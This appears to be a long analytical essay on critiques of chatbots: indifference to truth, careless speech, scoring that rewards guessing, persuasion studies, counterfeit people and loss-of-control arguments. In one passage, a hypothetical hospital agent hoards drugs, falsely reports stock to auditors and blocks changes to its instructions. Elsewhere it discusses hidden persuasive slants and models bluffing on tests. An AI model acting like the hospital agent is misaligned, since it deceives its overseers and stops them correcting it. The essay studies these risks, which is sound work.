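Frankfurt's word had entered the academic debate by July 2023, when Zhan and colleagues called ChatGPT "an expert bullshitting machine" while accepting that it did not deceive anyone intentionally. They saw further dishonesty in people, since companies exaggerated what the program could do and users persuaded themselves that it thought as they did. Hicks and colleagues supplied a full argument a year later. It runs roughly as follows:

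1. Anyone who produces statements without regard for whether they are true is producing bullshit.
2. ChatGPT's developers designed it to produce text that reads like a person's, and did not design it to represent the world.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they follow from its design, so it aims to be convincing.
4. A stone has no regard for truth either, but ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions.
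5. So ChatGPT's output is bullshit, and that includes the sentences that are true.

The three philosophers call this "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to sound like someone with beliefs and intentions, but they admit that this conclusion depends on disputed views about the mind.

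An obvious objection is that a program with no intentions cannot be indifferent in the way a careless student is. Hicks and colleagues wrote the third premise to meet this objection, since a thing without intentions lacks concern for truth by default. But a thermometer has no intentions either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it so that the reading follows the temperature. An instrument's lack of concern for truth therefore shows very little. The important question is whether the process that produces the sentence responds to the facts, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

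The second premise is a fair account of pre-training, though even at that stage a model learns more about truth than the argument suggests. The OpenAI researchers cite work from 2022 showing that a model's internal activity, and its answers to questions about its own answers, help to predict whether it is right. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Before the later stages of training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The varying birthdays are a similar signal, because three different dates in three attempts show that the program has no good grounds for any of them.

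Defenders of the bullshit charge can reasonably reply that Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the truth but not let it govern what he says. An internal signal of doubt shows that the program can tell fact from fiction to some extent, but not that the signal controls the output. DeepSeek-V3 gave a date each time it was asked, despite the instruction to reply only if it knew.

Later training challenges the charge more directly, because developers use it to reward accuracy. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) accepts Frankfurt's description for a model that has not been fine-tuned or constrained. It also points out that commercial chatbots are trained towards truth among other goals, so they are not wholly unconcerned with it. The other goals cause problems, because the people who rate sample answers tend to prefer assertive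 ones and ones that match what they already think. The same training that reduces falsehoods can therefore reward a confident tone, and it made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated.

The argument succeeds against a raw language model, but only partly against the products people use. It does not establish that chatbots must be indifferent to truth, but it raises the testable question of how often a chatbot answers when its own signals suggest it should not.

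### Careless speech and the missing duty of truth

Wachter and colleagues, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed "careless speech" as a better name for the problem. A chatbot's answer to a factual question is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it contains an error, leans on a single school of thought, leaves out vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, or cites sources that do not support it. An answer can therefore be careless without containing a false statement. The researchers attribute the carelessness to the companies that design the product, so their theory does not require the program to have intentions.

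In one of their examples, from December 2023, they asked Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had not been indicted, but Bing produced a political scandal by merging facts about him and Donald Trump, and linked to a genuine Financial Times article about the two men's separate troubles.

Wachter and colleagues worry less about gross inventions of this kind than about small inaccuracies that only an expert would notice. They expect these inaccuracies to accumulate, as chatbots repeat majority views more often than minority ones and as new models train on text that older models wrote. The evidence for this is mostly by analogy. Image-generating models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. A teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia, and few people checked it.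 The Scots case shows that errors can survive for years in a trusted source, but a person made those errors. Wachter and colleagues concede that the harms are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to show that they are large.

They then searched European law for a duty to tell the truth and found very little. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones, and truth becomes relevant mainly when speech harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar interest. The Charter also binds public institutions far more than private companies. Some sectors have duties of truthfulness, but these usually fall on the person who uses a chatbot. An advertiser must describe a product accurately even if ChatGPT wrote the text, but ChatGPT's maker has no such duty. Some norms for researchers require honesty, but several are unenforceable recommendations. None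 of these rules covers a subtly misleading answer about history that defames no one and advertises nothing.

The most promising precedent they found was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, which chatbot answers resemble. They proposed a new legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech. According to the University of Oxford (2024), the duty would include being open about training data and limitations, and building fact checking and confidence scores into the output.

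A duty that broad would be hard to apply. Almost any short answer leaves out context that some expert considers vital, and many human-written textbooks would fail the test. Someone must also decide what counts as the truth on contested questions. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic procedures for that, which is reasonable, but most of the work of creating them remains. Confidence scores are easier to defend because a company can supply them without settling any dispute about history, as long as the program is rewarded for reporting doubt.

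### When guessing pays

At present, the incentive is mostly to guess. The OpenAI researchers examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark each answer simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating in the question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, guessing breaks even on average when the model's confidence is exactly t.

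For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better.

Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions. On 60 of the questions each has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 40 a 30% chance. One model answers everything, and the other answers only the first 60. On average they would score:

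| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | −36 |
| Answers only when 90% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

The two have identical knowledge, and the bluffer makes more than five times as many mistakes, but ordinary scoring still ranks it first. A company that wants to top the rankings will therefore build the bluffer.

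This gives the charge of indifference a more ordinary explanation than Frankfurt's. Part of what looks like a machine's disregard for truth results from how people chose to mark tests, and they could mark them differently. The OpenAI researchers want the penalty in the main tests that companies compete on, since a few specialised tests of hallucination would be too easy to ignore. OpenAI sells chatbots, so it suits the company to describe the problem as industry-wide. The arithmetic holds regardless of who presents it, but it does not show how much of the actual error rate comes from the marking.

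### Error rates in 2026 and the limits claimed in 2023

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, already penalises mistakes in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall in a range of economically relevant fields. The firm defines the main index, which runs from −100 to 100, so that refusals carry no penalty and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

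In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, at 68%. Early in the year the best model had reached 56%.

If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% without a definite answer. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 66% right and at most 12% wrong. It ranked higher because it withheld an answer more often. A test of specialised recall probably makes chatbots look worse than they are in everyday use, but it shows that strong models of the same period differ a good deal in how readily they give a wrong answer instead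 of withholding one.

Only some of the limits that critics described in 2023 look sound in this light. Kidd and Birhane wrote that these systems had no representation of uncertainty and that their architecture could not distinguish fact from fiction. The research on internal signals had already cast doubt on this in 2022. Wachter and colleagues similarly denied in 2024 that language models have any internal conception of confidence. A safer claim would have been that chatbots seldom told users when they were uncertain. That was true, and it was enough for Kidd and Birhane's psychological argument.

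Chomsky and colleagues' claim that chatbots have "ineradicable defects" has held up no better as a prediction about truthfulness. A pre-trained model may well reproduce both sides of the flat-earth question, but later training makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Error rates cannot settle Chomsky and colleagues' separate thesis that humans are born with a grammar that restricts which languages they can learn.

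*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, published by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala at the end of 2023, gave a mathematical version of the pessimistic claim. It contained an early form of the proof that pre-training leads to errors even under ideal conditions. The "must" in the title applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala noted that later training can reduce hallucination while making models less calibrated. In the 2025 paper, they and two colleagues described a program that would never hallucinate. It would answer questions from a fixed list, use a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, but hardly anyone would want to use it. Developers face a trade-off between how many questions a program answers and how many it gets wrong, and they can choose how to balance the two.

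Bender's claim that the problem "isn't fixable" has held up if a fix means eliminating errors. The leading models still give wrong answers, and widely used models in 2026 invented software packages at least as often as the best model of 2024 did. But her claim was too strong if a fix means fewer errors and more admissions of ignorance. Her reason, a mismatch between the technology and its use, has held up better because it depends on the use. Someone collecting ideas for a talk can tolerate a program that gets one answer in ten wrong, but a lawyer filing a brief cannot.

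## The charge that chatbots pass for people and manipulate them

Suppose a commenter in an online discussion of a local tax is polite, quotes the council's budget correctly and answers every question. Most readers will assume the commenter is a neighbour. If a property company is using a language model to write the comments under a made-up name, a fact-checker will find no errors in what they say about the tax, but readers will be wrong about who is writing.

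Making chatbots more accurate would not stop them from passing for people, and might make them better at it. Manipulation is a separate problem, since a program can exploit someone's loneliness even after telling them that it is software. The best-known essays of 2023 treated the two as one danger, on the assumption that people are easy to manipulate because they mistake the program for a person. Later experiments give that assumption little support.

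### Dennett and the comparison with counterfeit money

Daniel Dennett had written for decades about why people see minds in things. He called the habit the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. In an essay for The Atlantic on 16 May 2023, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he argued that an industry had grown up to exploit it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

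1. Counterfeiting money is a serious crime because it undermines the trust on which society depends.
2. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many digital settings.
3. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, and experts are no exception.
4. Powerful companies, governments and individuals can therefore use these systems to play on people's fears and talk them into policies that leave them open to more manipulation. Or people may give up and stop paying attention.
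5. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which neither manipulated nor passive citizens can give.
6. Unlike nuclear bombs, these systems can reproduce, and the fittest will multiply.
7. So governments should outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, with extremely severe penalties.

Dennett modelled his enforcement proposal on the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's currencies. Scanner manufacturers have installed software that recognises the pattern and prevents the note from being copied. Dennett wanted AI output to carry a watermark that was similarly hard to defeat, and he wanted the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that would interrupt a fake message with a warning. He also wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for misuse of their products, so that victims would not have to prove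 negligence or bad intent. He opposed capital punishment, but said it would be reassuring to know that executives and technicians risked life in prison.

The comparison with banknotes doesn't hold for Dennett's watermark, because the watermark would appear on the fakes and a forger would have good reason to leave it out. The constellation appears on genuine notes, so someone who copies a note also copies the mark and sets off the scanner.

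The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, disputed Dennett's history of counterfeiting. Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, thought that rulers punished counterfeiters harshly mainly because fake coins weakened their power to tax and pay in a currency they controlled. Counterfeits sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. This weakens the analogy, but Dennett's argument would lose little without its first premise, because fake people might destroy trust even if fake coins rarely did.

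Schliesser's political objections are harder to dismiss. He denied that large democracies depend on informed consent, because no citizen can be informed about everything, and parties, the press, interest groups and civil servants make up for much of what voters don't know. A defender of Dennett can answer that those institutions also consist of people who read messages from strangers, so fake persons could mislead them too. Schliesser also feared that governments would overreact and build a surveillance society to stop people from mistaking machines for persons. That worry is reasonable, since Dennett's proposal includes life sentences and message-checking software in every phone.

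Some philosophers thought that Dennett had contradicted himself. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that it is useful to treat it as having them, so they didn't see how he could call a convincing chatbot counterfeit. Other readers gave a good answer in the comments under Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. Dennett never said that every system with beliefs is a person. Two systems could be equally easy to predict in terms of beliefs and desires while only one was conscious. He could therefore grant that a chatbot has something like beliefs and still object when it passes for a human being.

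### Harari and the machine that writes scripture

Dennett was building on an essay that Yuval Noah Harari had published in The Economist on 28 April, under a headline announcing that AI had hacked the operating system of human civilization. The headline's metaphor and the passages that Dennett and Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quote suggest this argument:

1. Language is to civilization what an operating system is to a computer, so whoever masters language can interfere with everything that runs on it.
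2. AI tools can mass-produce political content, fake news stories and scriptures for new cults.
3. As far as anyone knew, people had written all the "drops", the anonymous posts behind the QAnon conspiracy movement, and bots had only helped to spread them. A future cult might revere texts that a machine wrote.
4. Readers will not be able to tell the difference. Harari closed by stating that a human had generated his essay, and then asking whether that was true.
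5. So the law should require AI to disclose that it is AI.

QAnon is an awkward example for this argument because it became a mass movement through texts that people wrote. One reader who replied to Schliesser made the same objection more generally: dating-app fraudsters and dishonest broadcasters already deceive people, and the people who fall for machines will be those who already fell for humans. Harari partly answers this in his later book, which, according to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, cites a study in which people saw through disinformation from humans but fell for the AI-generated kind. Scale also matters, because a fraudster can keep up only so many conversations at once, while a program that is no more convincing could hold thousands.

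The conclusion is also weaker than the premises. If the problem is the volume of propaganda, a label does not reduce it. Followers of a new cult might well be pleased that a superhuman machine had written their scripture. Disclosure helps in the case the fourth premise describes, where people would think differently if they knew a machine was involved.

### Reforming the platforms

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were more concerned with where people would encounter chatbots. Their May 2023 Atlantic essay, *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, opens with Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing, in which the chatbot described stealing nuclear launch codes and making a new virus. That opening is about losing control of AI, but the threats they go on to discuss concern social media. Haidt's summary, *AI Will Soon Make Social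 Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, lists torrents of garbage in public debate, personalised "super-influencers" working for companies, criminals or foreign agents, greater addiction among children, and an advantage for authoritarian governments over democracies.

Ravi Iyer, a former product manager at Meta whom Haidt had consulted, agreed with this diagnosis but thought most of the reforms would not work as written. *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* goes through them one by one:

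| Haidt and Schmidt's reform | Iyer's alternative |
|---|---|
| Authenticate all users, including bots | Make accounts earn a reputation that they can lose, without identifying their owners |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Register trustworthy material when someone creates or edits it |
| Open platform data to users, officials and researchers | Publish the results of companies' own product experiments |
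| Make platforms liable for some of what they promote | Write design standards, like building codes |
| Raise the age of "internet adulthood" to 16 and enforce it | None, since Iyer agreed |

Iyer has the better case on marking. His approach marks genuine material, as banknote printers do. A news agency has every reason to register its photographs, but people who mean harm will not label their fakes.

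Iyer's case against authentication is more mixed. He pointed out that eBay sellers behave well because they value their ratings, even if buyers never learn their surnames, and that anonymity protects dissidents in authoritarian countries. But reputation is a weak defence against fake people. As one of his readers noted about Reddit, anyone can open a new account for free, and a program could maintain good reputations on a thousand accounts until its owner needed them. Proving that each account belongs to a different person would stop this, but it would somewhat weaken the anonymity Iyer wanted to protect.

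### Schwitzgebel's rule against confusing machines

Most of these writers assumed that chatbots are not people and feared that the public would forget it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, thought that people could also fail to recognize a sentient system, meaning one capable of conscious experiences such as pleasure and pain. Experts generally agreed that the chatbots of 2023 were not sentient, but Schwitzgebel expected them to disagree about more advanced systems within a decade or two.

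He imagined a man called Sam who loses his job and can no longer afford the subscription for Joy, his AI companion. Joy seems terrified of being deleted. If she is sentient, Sam should consider real sacrifices to keep her, but if she isn't, he would be making them for nothing. When nobody knows whether she is sentient, either choice could be a serious moral mistake, and millions of people might face the same choice.

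Schwitzgebel's solution was to keep such cases from arising, and he proposed two rules for designers:

- **The excluded middle.** Build systems that clearly lack moral standing or systems that clearly have it, and avoid anything in between. He had argued for this in March 2023, in Daily Nous' *Don't Create AI Systems of Disputable Moral Status (Redux)*.
- **Emotional alignment.** Build systems that draw emotional responses appropriate to their real standing. A non-sentient chatbot should make its lack of feeling obvious, for instance by denying that it is conscious.

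A company that deliberately or negligently misled users could then owe them compensation for the excessive time or money they spent on a machine they believed was sentient.

Schwitzgebel conceded that the first rule might block research that could benefit people and future AI systems, and he offered it as default advice with exceptions. He did not discuss a problem with the second rule. If developers train every model to deny that it is conscious, the denials are no evidence either way, because a sentient system would give the same answer. The rule is safest where experts already agree, and he forecast that they will agree less and less often.

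### A companion, a cloned voice and an agent

These proposals differ on products that are not outright frauds, such as Replika, an app that offers an AI friend. Schwitzgebel reports that users who love their Replika typically recognise that it is not sentient. A clearly labelled companion bot is therefore not a counterfeit person, and neither Dennett's ban nor Harari's disclosure rule would apply to it. Someone could still become dependent on it, as the Belgian man's widow believed her husband had. Only the emotional alignment rule would address this dependence, and only if courts can decide how much affection towards software is appropriate.

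Whether a cloned voice deceives people depends largely on who chooses the words. If a woman who has lost her speech types a sentence and a program reads it out in her old voice, she is still the one speaking. But if she lets a language model answer her phone and callers think they have reached her, they are being deceived, even though she consented. Telling them would end the deception but might not save the friendship. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Mann and colleagues consider how copies of a person might affect the worth of relationships. A friend's call may be welcome partly because the friend cannot call everybody.

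An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might email strangers under its owner's name. A real person can still answer for the message, as when a secretary drafts a letter. But recipients often take a personal letter as a sign that someone thought them worth the effort, and an agent can send 10,000 of them in a morning. Dennett's ban would probably cover these emails if recipients believed that a human had written them, but life imprisonment is an absurd penalty for an automated sales email. Harari would be satisfied with a line saying that a program wrote it.

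### What the persuasion experiments found

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues reported an early test of manipulation two months before Harari's essay, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favor one side.

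People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant with the opposite slant had a similar effect in the other direction. The convenience of accepting suggestions explains only part of this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Few people noticed the slant, and only 30% rated the suggestions as unbalanced even when the assistant contradicted their own view.

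Jakesch and colleagues chose a very strong slant and a topic on which many people have no fixed opinion. They surveyed participants in the same session, so the experiment does not show that the change lasted. It does show that a program can influence people without posing as anyone, since the assistant had no name or personality and only suggested text in grey letters.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, opinion moved 9.4 points more than in a control group. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a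 written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Details about the user added less than half a point on average, which counts against the "personalised" part of Haidt and Schmidt's idea of super-influencers. But these were single conversations, so a companion chatbot that someone has used for months could still have a stronger effect.

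Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. Several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
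| Training open models on successful past conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to make information up | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. The models seem to have become less accurate because they packed in more claims. More persuasive models were often less accurate, but not always. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. How developers trained and instructed the models also mattered a great deal.

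By 2026 AI could beat very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and cut its messages to human length, it only tied with the debaters. People rated this restricted AI as more human-like than the unrestricted one, although it persuaded them less. This suggests that the AI's persuasive power did not come from seeming human.

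When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A brief change of mind may still matter if someone acts on it at once. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, so studies of opinion may poorly predict what people will do.

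In all these experiments the researchers paid people to take part, and unpaid voters may be less willing to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot.

Two studies tested the remedy that Harari and Dennett wanted. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans and told some of them that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a disclosure that used the European Union's label for AI-generated content. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did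 make it less persuasive.

This weakens the case for disclosure as a defence against propaganda, but the experiments used arguments about policy, whose merits don't depend on who makes them. When a caller claims to be a grandson who needs bail money, the only reason to pay is that he is the grandson. Labels should help most in cases like that, but the person running the program is already breaking the law and is least likely to use one.

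### Two ways of losing control

Dennett and Harari both began with machines passing for people and ended with the fear that people would no longer govern themselves. Dennett warned that counterfeit people would lead the public into "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Harari's hacked operating system is a similar idea, since the owner of a hacked computer no longer controls it. According to Philosophy Now, Harari argues in his later book that democracy can also fail without a dictator, when bots cause so much chaos in public debate that people stop trusting each other.

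Dennett's essay contains two versions of this fear. In one, powerful people use the systems to control everyone else's attention. The public loses control of its politics, but the machines do exactly what their owners want, so nothing has gone wrong from an engineer's point of view. This is not what the loss-of-control framing means. Laws on disclosure and liability at least target the right people in this version.

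The other version is in Dennett's sixth premise, where the systems themselves escape. He thought that counterfeit people were already manipulating humans into helping them reproduce, and that the smartest would survive and multiply. He offered no evidence that this had started in 2023, but something like this selection is easy to set up. In the 2025 experiments, the second model kept whichever reply was most likely to change someone's mind, which made chatbots more persuasive and less accurate, although nobody had asked for inaccuracy. The researchers built that process and could switch it off, whereas Dennett feared one that nobody could. He proposed the same watermarks and prison sentences against it, but these depend on having a manufacturer to punish.

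## Loss of control, and where it overlaps with falsehood

Dennett feared that counterfeit people would multiply until nobody could stop them. This was a variation on an older worry about loss of control, which means that an AI system acts against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. ChatGPT acted against OpenAI's intentions when it invented six court cases, but this was not loss of control, because OpenAI could have switched it off.

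### Misuse, accident, dependence and loss of control

Suppose that a hospital has an AI agent order its drugs. Several quite different things could go wrong:

- **Misuse.** A clerk tells the agent to order extra opioids and sells them. The agent does exactly what its user wants.
- **Accident.** The agent misreads a decimal point and orders ten times too much insulin. A pharmacist notices, cancels the order and has the fault repaired.
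- **Dependence.** After ten years nobody at the hospital remembers how to order drugs without the agent. The staff can switch it off whenever they like, but patients would go without medicine.
- **Loss of control.** Managers have told the agent to prevent shortages. It hoards drugs, reports false stock levels to the auditors and blocks every attempt to change its instructions.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 recognised one of these boundaries. Their declaration separates intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

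### The argument and the objections of 2023

Philosophers and computer scientists had worked out the case for worrying about loss of control years before ChatGPT. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are building more and more capable systems that pursue goals.
2. They cannot reliably specify the goals they want, and they understand too little of how the systems work to check which goals they got.
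3. A capable system with the wrong goal will tend to resist correction, because it is less likely to reach the goal if people change it or switch it off.
4. A system that is capable enough could resist successfully.
5. So people could lose control of it.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper responded angrily to the first premise. In a statement on the March pause letter, they complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They think a language model has no aims of its own. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute, attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it.

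Defenders of the argument can answer that a system does not need a mind to pursue a goal. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that it finds a way around its opponent's moves. The premise does not excuse anyone either, since the owner of an escaped tiger is responsible for it precisely because nobody can control it. The objection was stronger against the products of the time. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had written a book about the problem of control, conceded in April 2023 that GPT-4 had limited ability to form and carry out complex plans.

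Some academic versions of the argument do depend on a humanlike machine. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many that tied the danger to consciousness or sentience. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. These papers are easy to criticize, but the review left out books and preprints, where several of the most careful versions of the argument appeared, including most of the works on control that the March letter cited.

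Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), explained the second premise to two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People ask for something that is not quite what they want, and the system finds whatever best satisfies the request, which nobody can foresee. For example, a program told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the race. The students' paper, Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), also records the usual engineering objection, which is that developers can release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, replied that with AI there may be only one chance to get something right. Trial and error works only while people can still correct the system after an error, so the objection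 succeeds only if the third premise is false.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the third premise. He argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in. But the premise does not depend on such an urge, because the hospital's agent might hide its stock levels just because it predicts more shortages if the managers change its instructions. Developers might still find a way to train systems that accept correction whatever their goal. In 2023 both sides were mostly reasoning about machines that did not exist yet.

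Gary Marcus doubted the last steps of the argument. In an interview that CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he told the news agency AFP that the scenarios for human extinction were "not that concrete". The complaint is fair, because the argument concludes only that people could lose control and gives no probability. James Koppel, a software researcher whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems, but nobody had a method for telling a 1% chance from one in a million.

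### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter combined concerns about falsehood and loss of control. Its best-known passage opens with the question "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The next questions are about lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the last is whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

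The recommendations were just as mixed. The institute wanted watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, and liability for harm that AI causes. It also wanted governments to track highly capable AI systems and the computing power they use, and to fund safety research. The first footnote cites the "stochastic parrots" paper next to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that escape human control.

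However, the central demand mainly addressed one of the concerns. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that systems already on the market could stay there. A pause would therefore have done nothing about the chatbots that were inventing crimes and court cases that spring, unless the laboratories used the time to make them more accurate, as the letter also urged. The demand was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, one of the "stochastic parrots" researchers, found it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

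The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May, declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it by that date, including top executives from three leading AI companies.

The statement does not mention false output or explain how extinction would come about. Somebody who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as somebody who feared runaway machines, so a signature is weak evidence that the signatory accepted the argument about control. The security expert Bruce Schneier later explained that he had signed because of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not because of the word "extinction". In *AI Extinction Statement Press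 Release*, the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation among the immediate risks that the world had to deal with alongside the risk of extinction, rather than presenting it as a rival concern.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a narrower appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures for that appeal and 31,810 for the pause letter.

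### Who signed which

If truth and control had belonged to separate camps, the critics of falsehood and counterfeit persons should be missing from both lists. Several of them are there:

| Published lists | People |
|---|---|
| Both | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy |
| Pause letter only | Yuval Noah Harari, Gary Marcus |
| Extinction statement only | Daniel Dennett, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Adam Kalai |
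| Neither | Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Celeste Kidd, Abeba Birhane, Jonathan Haidt, Eric Schmidt, Eric Schwitzgebel, Yann LeCun |

A name missing from either list is weak evidence that the person did not sign. The institute printed only a selection of prominent people from the 27,565 who had signed the pause letter by 5 May 2023, and the center's list may also be incomplete. Marcus, however, certainly chose not to sign the extinction statement, since CGTN reported that decision.

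Still, Dennett signed the extinction statement two weeks after publishing his essay on counterfeit people. Harari signed the pause letter a month before the essay on AI and language appeared. Kalai, who signed the extinction statement, later proved that language models will hallucinate under certain conditions. Some scholars from outside computer science signed both the letter and the statement, including the philosopher Huw Price and the psychologist Joshua Greene, although Price already knew the subject, having co-founded a research centre on existential risk.

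Marcus gave the fullest account of how one person could hold both views. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called language models unreliable, a poor basis for facts, and nowhere near human-level intelligence, but thought they could still "rip apart our social fabric". Marcus added that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks. On this view, unreliability is itself a control problem. Companies tried to make their chatbots accurate and failed, so there is little reason to be confident that they could make a stronger system obey. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus reported disagreeing with Hinton about whether neural networks understand anything but sharing most of Hinton's concerns.

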